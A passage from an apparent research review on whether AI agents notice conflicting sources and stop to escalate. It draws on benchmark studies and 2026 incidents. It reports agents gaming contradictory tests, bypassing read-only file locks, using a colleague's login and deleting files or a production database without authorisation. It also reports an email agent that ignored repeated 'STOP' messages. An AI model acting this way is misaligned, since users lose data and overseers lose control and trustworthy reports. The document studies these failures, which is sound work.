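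All of those models are now old. A more recent test in *ConflictScore*, by Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), is less encouraging about prompts. They gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contentious questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt didn't mention conflict, a second briefly told the model to hedge and acknowledge disagreement, and a third gave detailed rules, such as naming the source of each claim and avoiding definite statements unless the sources agreed. Software then split each report into single claims and measured the share that some documents supported and others contradicted, with a lower share being better.

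| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

No instruction improved the result by as much as 2 points, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B worse. The measure may partly explain this. Liu and colleagues point out that a balanced sentence such as "one study found a benefit and another found none" can be split into two one-sided claims, each of which counts against the model. Cattan and colleagues judged whole responses and saw their largest gain on the same sort of contentious question. Their prompts also made the model identify the disagreement before writing, while Liu and colleagues' prompts told it how to write, so either the measure or the prompts could explain the gap between the two studies' results.

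*EnterpriseRAG* (August 2026) tested 13 models on 983 business tasks with long lists of instructions and imperfect search results. Models reliably handled conflicts better when the prompt included explicit rules for them, but the best model, DeepSeek-R1, still recognised only 44.3% of factual contradictions. A refund agent that did no better would fail to escalate more than half of its conflicts, even if it escalated every one it noticed. Rules about missing evidence worked less well, and models often answered when the instructions required them to refuse.

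Documents can also contradict a database, as when a customer's email and the order record give different delivery dates. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) paired text with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. Mistral-Large-2512's score on one measure fell from 84.9% to 53.7% when the two conflicted.

### When the wrong answer has more copies

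Shops that update a policy rarely delete every old copy, so a search may return one current page and three old ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such imbalances. Its dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born, where the name could mean the basketball player or a professor. Each question comes with an average of five or six documents. Some support different valid answers, some are irrelevant and some contain a planted error. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no planted error. With all the documents in a single prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed 32.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%.

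The researchers then took 200 questions with two valid answers and varied how many documents supported each. When one answer had three documents and the other had one, Llama 3.3 70B was more likely to leave out the less-supported answer, and its score fell by up to 8%. Adding documents that repeated the same false answer cut its score by 46%. Neither result is surprising, since independent sources that agree are usually more reliable. But three copies of an old policy aren't independent, so they should count no more than one.

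Wang, Prasad and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model to keep the majority from outweighing a single document. Each copy answers from its own document, another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies can then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on RAMDocs only from 32.6% to 34.4%. The score rose more, from 27.3% to 43.1%, on FaithEval, a dataset where the documents conflict but only one answer is right.

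Conflicts can also get lost when agents divide up the reading. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (November 2026) tested three models with worker agents reading the documents and a lead agent writing a report without seeing them. More conflicts were lost this way than when the lead could read the documents itself, mostly after the workers read them but before the evidence reached the lead. A worker that reads only the 30-day page has no reason to mention that the number is disputed. In the debate method, every copy answers the same specific question, so differing answers are easier to spot.

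### Systems that check for conflicts before answering

Several systems from 2026 add software that looks for disagreements before the model writes its answer. *ConflictRAG* compares the retrieved documents in pairs, which means ten comparisons for five documents. A small classifier handles most pairs and sends the doubtful ones to a language model. The system then applies a different rule to each type of conflict:

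- For contradictory facts, it ranks the sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others.
- For information from different times, it prefers the newest source.
- For opinions, it presents all the views.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 68.9% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of conflicting evidence, compared with 49.2% for ordinary RAG. But the same model scored 63.1% with a single prompt to find, classify and resolve conflicts, so the prompt alone produced about 70% of the improvement. The model that graded the answers may also have given the system higher marks because its answers were more elaborate. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts, the system's scores across their benchmarks fell by a little over 2 points.

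The paper also reports a combined score, CARS:

$$\text{CARS} = 0.35\,\text{AC} + 0.25\,\text{CDA} + 0.25\,\text{RA} + 0.15\,\text{SF}$$

AC is the share of correct answers, CDA measures conflict detection, RA rates how suitably the system resolved the conflict, and SF measures faithfulness to the sources. The system leads the single prompt on CARS by 0.705 to 0.435, but the difference in correct answers contributes only 0.02 of that 0.27-point lead. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that CARS "structurally favors systems with explicit conflict modules".

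Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, turned disagreement into a number that decides how the model responds. A small model judges how strongly each document supports each possible answer and how much it leaves undecided. For two documents, the overall uncertainty is

$$U = h + 0.6K$$

where $h$ is the product of the two undecided shares and $K$ is the conflict, found by multiplying the support that the documents give to different answers. Below 0.35 the model answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it describes the disagreement, and at 0.65 or above it abstains.

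If a refund page gives 0.8 of its support to "30 days" and leaves 0.2 undecided, and a second page does the same for "45 days", then $K$ is 0.64, $h$ is 0.04 and $U$ is about 0.42, so the model describes the disagreement. If both pages had supported 30 days, $U$ would have been 0.04 and the model would have answered directly. As the two contradictory pages become more definite, $U$ rises toward 0.60 but never exceeds it. At these settings, two clear documents that contradict each other never make the system abstain, which it does only when the evidence is weak. A developer who wanted a person to settle such conflicts would have to trigger the handover when $U$ is in the middle range.

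Hossain and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 70B on questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence. It acknowledged the disagreement without committing to one side in 51.2% of cases (adjusted after a human audit), compared with 12.1% for ordinary RAG. It also abstained in 39.2% of cases, compared with 5.2% for ordinary RAG.

Software can also check the answer after the model has drafted it. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them which of their claims the documents disputed, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points in four models. Pointing out specific conflicts raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, more than a general instruction to consider the evidence, which reached 86.8%. Models could still follow the majority of documents when it was wrong, though. One model correctly answered that Singapore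 bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents contradicted it.

### Two versions of a refund policy

On 10 March, a customer asks to return a coffee machine bought on 1 February, 37 days earlier. One version of the shop's refund policy allows 30 days and another allows 45. The agent has these instructions: "If two policies disagree, follow the one with more authority. If they have equal authority, follow the later one. If that doesn't settle it, send both to a supervisor."

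| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The 45-day version is an unapproved draft | Refuse the refund |
| Both are official, and the 45-day version took effect on 1 January | Pay the refund |
| Both are official, and the 45-day version took effect on 15 February | Escalate, unless the policy says whether it covers earlier purchases |
| Both are official and neither has a date | Escalate |

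The agent can fail before any of these rows apply, by not noticing the conflict. Its search may return only one version, or both without showing how they relate. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction project where a 2024 amendment replaced parts of documents from 2020 and 2022. An ordinary search for the required grade of concrete returns all three documents, because it matches wording and doesn't identify which text replaces another.

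Then the agent has to decide whether the difference is a real conflict. *Policy Central* (2026), which looks for contradictions in police policies, counts two instructions as conflicting only if nobody could follow both for the same subject in the same circumstances. Deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for the same report conflict, but a general rule and a written exception to it don't. Even a real conflict may not affect the case at hand. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an $80 refund whose approval limit changes while the agent is working. The payment can still go ahead if the new limit is $90, but it must stop if the limit is $50. Likewise, a customer who returned the coffee machine after 20 days would qualify under both versions, so sending that case to the supervisor would be over-escalation.

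At 37 days the versions give opposite answers, so the agent tries to follow the more authoritative one. It may not be able to tell which version is official, since a retrieved passage can lose its "draft" heading. It may also trust the version with more copies. In *ConflictRAG*, a model that simply picked the most credible source agreed with human judges on 78.3% of factual conflicts, and the system's ranking formula agreed on 82.7%, so even the formula chose wrongly about one time in six. A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by stating which sources take priority, for example "documents in the approved-policies folder outrank everything else".

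If the 45-day version took effect on 15 February, it is the later one, but the customer bought the machine two weeks before that. Courts often face this problem. According to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), the version of a law that applies is generally the one in force when the relevant events happened, though there are exceptions. A shop can be more generous to earlier customers, but it has to say so. An agent that reads "follow the later one" as "use the newest page" would pay the refund without considering whether the 45-day version covers this purchase.

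Models already tend to make that mistake. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a study of French tax law, found that leading models consistently applied current law to questions about earlier dates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) used software to extract the relevant date from the question and discard every version of the law not in force on that date. This beat all the other methods it tested, and accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter. The shop could filter its policies by purchase date in the same way, once it has decided that the purchase date determines which policy applies.

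A different ranking could reverse the outcome. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for business AI systems, compares policies first by priority, then by effect (a rule that denies an action beats one that allows it), then by specificity, and last by version. If both refund policies have the same priority, the 30-day version wins because it refuses the refund, and the agent never compares their dates. Adding tie-breakers reduces the supervisor's workload, but it also settles cases the shop might have wanted her to see.

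If authority and date don't settle the matter, the agent should send both versions to the supervisor. It might instead tell the customer, "Our policy allows 30 days," without telling anyone that another version exists. Hiding the conflict hardly lowers ordinary accuracy scores. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the part of their system that reports conflicts, correct answers on one dataset fell from 71.4% to 70.1%, while the system's transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. The agent could also make the mistake of telling the customer, but not the supervisor, that the policies disagree. To guard against both mistakes, the instructions could require the agent to record the two passages, their dates and the rule it used to choose between them.

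### Conflicting records in medicine and law

Medical sources conflict for much the same reasons as shop policies. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes conflicts between guidelines from different organisations, for different diseases and from different updates, which are a particular problem for patients with several illnesses. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), for which authoritative guidelines contradict each other. It warns that ordinary RAG, used on these guidelines, returns the most relevant passage without mentioning that another source disagrees.

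Other medical systems compare a patient's records. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) tests whether models can find inconsistencies between doctors' notes and the structured tables in the same patient's file. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) compares what patients say in conversation with their clinical record, and marks whether a mismatch is an immediate safety risk, such as an unreported allergy. The system only passes this mark to other software, which can use it to put urgent findings first, though the mark could easily trigger a call to a nurse.

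These medical and legal studies measure whether a system finds a discrepancy or gives the right answer, not whether it hands the case to a doctor or a lawyer. CONFLICTS, RAMDocs and the conflict-checking systems have the same limitation. A high score on any of them is evidence that a model can take the first steps towards escalating a source conflict, but not that it would contact anyone.

Two designs specify a handover. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent with conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason such as "policy_conflict", and the software then opens an escalation to the appropriate person. *CAGE-1* (2026) describes an agent answering a manager's question about an employee's leave using an outdated policy page, a remembered exception for someone else, and a stricter rule for the employee's location. The agent should follow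 the current and local rules, ignore the old exception and escalate any request for a new one. Both papers describe how a system should behave, but don't provide evidence that models behave this way.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) already contains much of the material for a proper test. It has 80 business policies, each with a current document and a superseded one, and 240 questions about them. Researchers could remove the dates and approval marks from some of the pairs, give an agent a supervisor to contact, and count separately how often it escalates the pairs it can settle and the pairs it can't.

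## Do instructions to stop and ask hold when they obstruct the task?

An agent that stops to ask leaves its task unfinished, at least for a while, so an escalation rule competes with the instruction to finish it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put agents under this kind of pressure. In some, the agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule, while in others it can do more than anyone authorised.

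### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code and compare the result with an expected value. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made ordinary programming tasks impossible by altering their tests. Suppose the specification says that a function should return 2 for some input. In the "one-off" version, the test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second one expects 3 for the same input, so no correct program can pass both.

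An agent that follows the specification will therefore fail the tests, and should report the contradiction. It can pass only by breaking the specification or tampering with the tests, so the researchers call the share of tasks it passes its cheating rate. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which newer models have since replaced.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on 103 short programming problems with conflicting tests. All four prompts forbid changing the tests. The loosest also instructs the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is contradictory, so "cheating" is a harsh word for what the model does under that prompt. The next prompt drops the demand to pass. Under either of these two prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the problems.

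The strictest prompt tells the model to evaluate the tests critically and, if any of them contradict the specification, to "STOP, identify them and explain why they are incorrect". It also forbids tailoring the code to the tests. With this prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the problems and o3 on 33%. None of the four prompts, including this one, had a statistically significant effect on how many of the original, solvable problems the models solved.

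The same approach worked much less well on tasks from large software projects. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rates on the conflicting versions.

| Instruction | Short problems | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to stop | over 85% | 66% |
| Stop if a test contradicts the specification | 1% | 54% |
| Stop, with an option to flag the problem for a person | – | 9% |

On the large projects, the instruction to stop lowered GPT-5's rate by only 12 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 5, from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but their prompts suggest a few possible ones. The version for large projects tells the model to stop if it finds a flawed test, but leaves out the requests to evaluate the tests critically and explain what is wrong with them. The same prompt also tells the agent to use feedback from failed tests to "iterate and improve your solution"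 and allows it up to ten submissions, which competes with the instruction to stop.

The contradiction may also be harder to recognise in a large project. In one task, the agent had to replace outdated database settings with newer ones, but the altered test required the outdated value to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned that its code should remain compatible with the old settings, so it gave the outdated value precedence. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the requirement or was making an excuse. An instruction to stop when a test is wrong doesn't help if the model has persuaded itself the test is reasonable.

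### A way to report the problem

In the main experiment on large projects, the agent had no way to submit an objection. It had to complete a fixed number of turns and kept receiving messages about failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent submit the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention" if it found an error in the task, which would end the run immediately.

Giving the models a way to report flawed tasks lowered cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The models solved slightly fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they flagged some that were sound. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so a developer can't assume that a reporting channel will work for one model because it works for another.

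GPT-5's improvement suggests that it could recognise the contradiction in most of the tasks where it had previously cheated, but lacked a clear alternative to carrying on. In terms of the five steps in the first section, the model could probably detect the problem, and the prompt told it to stop, but it had no working channel to a person.

Part of the improvement may come from ending the run, because an agent that has flagged a task can't go on to cheat after another failed test. This probably explains only a small part, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised average cheating on the conflicting tasks across all the models from 33% to 38%, a much smaller change than GPT-5's 45 points.

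The flag comes closest in these studies to a complete escalation instruction, since it specifies when to stop and how to hand over. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to replace "stop if two policies disagree" with "if two policies disagree, send both to the supervisor with the escalation tool". No person read the flags, so this experiment doesn't show whether an agent would wait for a slow reply, or what it would do if a person told it to carry on.

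Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left other ways to cheat. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents scored lower on solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work.

### Writing down what the agent may do

An agent can also overstep when the task is possible. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about anything it wasn't sure of, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, deleted all five files.

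Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if nobody authorised it and it changes something or reads sensitive information. To measure the effect of stating the limits, they wrote 76 scenarios in pairs that were identical except that one member of each pair contained a block headed "Scope of consent". They ran all of them in Claude Code with three models. The table gives the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

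| Model in Claude Code | With the scope block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The block stated what the agent was allowed to do rather than simply telling it to ask first, so this result shouldn't be taken as evidence that telling an agent to ask prevents overeager actions. The best-known figure, the rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, comes from Zhipu's GLM-4.6 running in Anthropic's harness. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the number of scenarios with an overeager action rose from 3 to 12 out of 76.

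These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. When Qu and colleagues repeated the MiniMax runs without the block, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% (5 scenarios) instead of 21.1% (16 scenarios). The count with the block was 3.

The effect was also much smaller in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which varied several other features too, such as the wording of the request and the number of irrelevant files. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios with no mention of limits, 12.2% of those with a hint in a project file, and 11.8% of those that explicitly put some things out of scope. The 2.6-point gap between the first and last figures could easily be due to chance. For MiniMax-M2.7, the gap was 3.1 points.

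An average is no less valid when other features vary evenly, and real requests vary too, though Qu and colleagues describe the effect as diluted by this variation. The 76 pairs were hand-picked, and the researchers treat 17 points as an upper bound. The larger benchmark has enough scenarios to rule out an average effect of that size, but not one of 8 or 9 points.

GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with a scope block, but it did so in about one in eight of the larger set even when the prompt stated the limits. In one of those runs, in the OpenHands harness, it removed a folder containing a file marked "do not delete", treating the folder as left over from earlier work. Stating the limits may be enough when a task is simple and the limits stand out, but it may be much less effective in a cluttered project.

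Software scores the runs by fixed rules, which also introduces some error. People checked a sample of 50 runs and agreed with 19 of the 25 that the software had marked as overeager. They found no overeager runs that it had missed.

### Why the harness comparisons disagree

Qu and colleagues ran the same models in four harnesses and found large differences in how often they overstepped. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. They conclude that the harness matters more than the model, and attribute OpenHands's lower rate to its practice of asking before it continues.

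*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, used the same four harnesses. Its results for Sonnet 4.6 rank OpenHands last instead of first.

| Harness running Sonnet 4.6 | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

A change in scoring probably explains most of this. The first study looked for specific forbidden actions. *SNARE* also counted any run that added or deleted a file when the task hadn't called for it, even if the user would have been happy with the change, so a harness could score badly just by leaving harmless working files behind. *SNARE* also ran more of the kinds of scenario that had already triggered overeager behaviour, so its rates are higher than ordinary use would produce.

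Even within the first study, the harness comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for permission. Qu and colleagues switched off confirmation in the harnesses, including OpenHands, so the software never made an agent wait for approval. They gave OpenHands runs ten minutes and the others five, and excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. The harnesses also had their own system prompts and tools. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, as with the harnesses in UnderSpecBench. To do that, researchers would need to use one harness and vary only whether it asks for permission.

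### Wording that permits, forbids or says nothing

The scenarios in *SNARE* can explicitly allow a risky action, explicitly forbid it, imply either, or leave the user's wishes unstated. Any permission or prohibition can appear in the request or somewhere the agent might come across it, such as a project's README file or a code comment. Of 10,000 runs with five models, including Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 19.5% counted as overeager.

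The study lists the 26 scenarios that most consistently produced overeager behaviour, each in at least 80% of the model and harness combinations that ran it, but it doesn't give an overall rate for each type of wording. Twelve of the 26 scenarios forbade the action, seven of them explicitly, while eleven permitted it and three didn't mention it. If wording had made no difference and the five types of wording were equally common, the expected numbers would be about ten, ten and five. So a prohibition didn't keep a scenario off the list, but a list of the worst cases can't show how much prohibitions help on average.

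The scoring rule is so broad that it counts permitted actions as overeager. In one scenario, the text explicitly allowed the agent to tidy unrelated code, but the rule still counted all 19 combinations that ran this scenario as overeager. If permission can't lower a score, prohibition may not lower it either, because the same stray file counts against the agent in both cases.

To put pressure on the agents, software also made one or two random additions to the prompt before each run, such as a claim that a demonstration was due in five minutes or an invitation to "clean up anything else". An agent could find a prohibition in the README and an invitation to do more in the user's message. This is a source conflict, and the best response would often be to ask. But the study didn't measure whether agents asked, and it doesn't separate the scenarios with a prohibition that got such an invitation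 from those that didn't.

### Locked files in realistic sessions

Agents may behave differently in a test if they recognise it as one. Lim and Neo (2026) reduced this problem in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* by starting from 100 real Claude Code sessions that programmers had published. They cut each session partway through and had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue it by writing the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, all much newer than the models in *ImpossibleBench*.

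Another copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash then compared the transcripts with real ones from other sessions. It judged the continued sessions more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that the model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 5 of 900 runs the agent mentioned some suspicion that the situation was artificial, but it never said outright that it was in a test.

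In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file to finish its task, but the file was read-only. The three models bypassed the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, although they could have told the user and waited.

This might have been a misunderstanding, because a file can be read-only by accident. So Lim and Neo ran the same 100 sessions again with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions.

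A plain prohibition therefore worked very well for two models, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. This result is the strongest evidence here that an instruction can hold when it obstructs the task, because the models are recent, the sessions look real, and the two sets of runs differ only in the rule. The rule also named the specific file protection that the agent was about to meet, so the agent didn't have to judge whether it was "unsure".

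Kimi K3 failed in at least two ways. In one session it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then concluded that it needed "to work around it", so it had read the rule but ranked it below finishing the task. In another it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and left the file alone. Lim and Neo didn't try either remedy, but a clearer order of priority might help in the first case, and a reminder just before the agent edits a file might help in the second.

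They also had a model score how far each agent went beyond its instructions, from 1 to 10. With the rule in place, the average fell from 1.75 to 1.15 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 1.79 to 1.26 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's average rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, even though it bypassed far fewer locks. Counting only bypassed locks would have shown a large improvement in all three models.

The rule prohibited certain actions but didn't require the agents to ask anyone, so an agent could obey it by asking, by giving up, or by finishing the job in some other way that the user wouldn't want. Lim and Neo don't report how often the agents asked the user.

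### When the user only asks a question

Lim and Neo also tested agents without giving them any rule to follow. In one scenario the simulated user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?", and the agent overstepped if it created, edited or deleted any file. Kimi K3 did so in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The scoring counted edits to comments and documentation, so some of these changes were trivial. Even so, a developer who wants an agent to explain before acting should put that in the instructions.

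In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. The true tendency may be higher, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login. After DeepSeek V4 Pro used it in one session, the user objected and asked whether the model could undo the change or the user should handle it. DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed that undoing the change meant using the colleague's account again, but did so anyway instead of leaving the decision to the user.

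Lim and Neo cite 2026 reports from three developers that found similar behaviour in their own models. The reports include system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Moonshot reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, Anthropic reported rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get past restrictions, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exceeded the user's authorisation to keep a task running. Anthropic and OpenAI found such cases by monitoring their own staff's use of the models. These cases confirm that the problem occurs outside experiments, but a single case found by monitoring can't show whether a different instruction would have prevented it.

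### Understanding the rule or reacting to its wording

An instruction may have a large effect in a test because the model understood what the rule is for, or just because the prompt named what the test measures. Qu and colleagues favour the second explanation for their scope block. They argue that when a prompt spells out the limits, the agent stops working them out for itself and checks its actions against the text.

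Their results would look the same if the agents fully understood the limits once they knew them. Nothing in the folder of five files shows whether the user wants to keep the old passwords, so even an agent with perfect understanding couldn't know without being told. Whether an agent understands a limit or only matches its wording matters when it meets something the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that has only matched "don't delete the passwords" might still delete the only copy of the customer records.

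*ImpossibleBench* includes solvable versions of its tasks, so it offers a partial check on whether models told to stop do so indiscriminately. Moon's small models declined nearly everything once the prompt offered them the phrase "I abstain", whatever confidence threshold it set. By contrast, with the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt, GPT-5 almost never passed the contradictory tests but solved about as many of the sound problems as before, so it was distinguishing between the two kinds of task, not just reacting to the word "STOP".

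But the prompt also described the exact situation the researchers had created. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether the same instruction would make GPT-5 stop for a different problem, such as contradictory parts of a specification. And if GPT-5 understood the rule well, it is odd that it cheated 1% of the time on short problems and 54% of the time on large projects. The weaker wording and the lack of a way to report a problem may explain some of that gap.

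The locked-file experiment has a similar ambiguity, because its rule both forbade the agents to unlock files and implied that the locks were deliberate. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a third set of sessions in which the instructions say only that the files are locked on purpose. If that alone stopped the bypassing, the models had mostly mistaken the locks for faults. However, in one session without any rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a lock as deliberate, removed it anyway and never told the user, which counts against this explanation.

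Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about instructions in general. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, they argue that coding agents break limits because they misuse their tools, not because they lack knowledge, so better prompting wouldn't solve the problem. Their written guidelines and purpose-built tools together reduced misbehaviour by 52% in one harness and 32% in another. The study covers a wide range of faults, such as failing to read a necessary file, and the argument is plausible for many of them. But it is too strong as a general claim, since a short rule was enough to stop GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from bypassing locked files.

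A shop can test its escalation rule by changing the wording and the facts separately. First, it could rewrite "if two policies disagree, send both to the supervisor" in several equivalent ways and run the same refund cases with each version. If the number of escalations changes a lot, the agent is sensitive to the phrasing. The shop could then keep the wording and change the cases so that the two policies still differ but the customer qualifies for a refund under both. An agent that understands the rule's purpose should pay those refunds without asking. It should still escalate when a policy contradicts an email from the supervisor, even though the rule mentions only policies.

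## Why do escalation instructions fail in everyday use?

Researchers can repeat an experiment with a different instruction, but an incident in everyday use happens once, often without a full record. Published incidents can show how many different things go wrong, but not how often rules fail, because agents that ask when they should don't make the news. Four cases from 2026 had four different causes, as far as anyone can tell from outside.

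| Incident | Instructions the agent had | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta manager's email (February) | Suggest what to delete, but wait for approval | Rule lost |
| A Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's production database (April) | Don't guess, and don't run destructive git commands unless asked | Rule present but not followed, and partly too narrow |
| An OpenAI research model spent someone else's test cryptocurrency (June) | Publish the contracts, with no permission to spend other people's funds | Permission reasoned away |
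| An OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list (reported in August) | Nothing about other members' bookings | Rule never given |

### A rule lost in a summary

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is an agent program that ran on her own computer. In the posts that Willison quotes, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds, but doesn't name the model that OpenClaw was running.

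Yue blamed compaction, in which a harness summarises the earlier part of a long conversation. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger it, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. This is plausible, because the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox that was presumably too small to trigger compaction. She had also typed the rule into the chat, where a summary can drop it, rather than into the system prompt.

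This isn't proven, though, because neither Willison nor Windows Central reproduces the summary, which would settle the matter. Losing the words "don't action" wouldn't explain the deletions by itself, since the rest of the request only asked for suggestions. Either the summary also distorted the task, or something else led the agent to act. Another user suggested that OpenClaw's instruction files might have included instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find but might have missed one, adding, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

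Compaction is an even weaker explanation for what happened next. Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes. The agent kept running commands, one of them labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and Yue had to run to the computer to shut the program down. Her messages were new, so the summary that dropped her first instruction couldn't have dropped them. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on.

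### A rule that named the wrong commands

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch between login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token the agent had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. The volume held live customer data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place.

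PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption before the company recovered its data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. A sensible employee would see that someone who forbids overwriting code without permission also doesn't want their database deleted, but the agent had to infer this.

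The reply also quoted a second rule, in capitals, against guessing. This rule did apply, because the agent hadn't checked whether the volume served only the staging environment. But to follow it, the agent would have had to recognise that it was guessing. The agents in UnderSpecBench often acted on the wrong target too, so confident mistakes about what a command will affect are not unusual. Crane concludes that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules failed. That is fair for the rule against guessing, but the git rule didn't cover this case.

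Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the software that was supposed to enforce the restriction. Faults in the software around the model can therefore be at least partly responsible when an agent ignores an instruction.

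Another agent announced what it was going to do but didn't wait for an answer. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for AI practitioners and machine learning engineers, was using Claude Code to move a website. According to The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It then ran that command, which removes everything tracked in a configuration file. Someone reading along might have had time to object, but escalation requires the agent to stop.

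### A doubt that the model settled for itself

On 26 June, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a training task that involved a cryptocurrency trading prototype. It had to publish contracts, small programs that run on a blockchain, on a test network called Sepolia. Publishing them requires a fee in a test currency with no value outside the network. OpenAI wrote in its incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, that it "supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission to spend funds" from any account the model found for itself.

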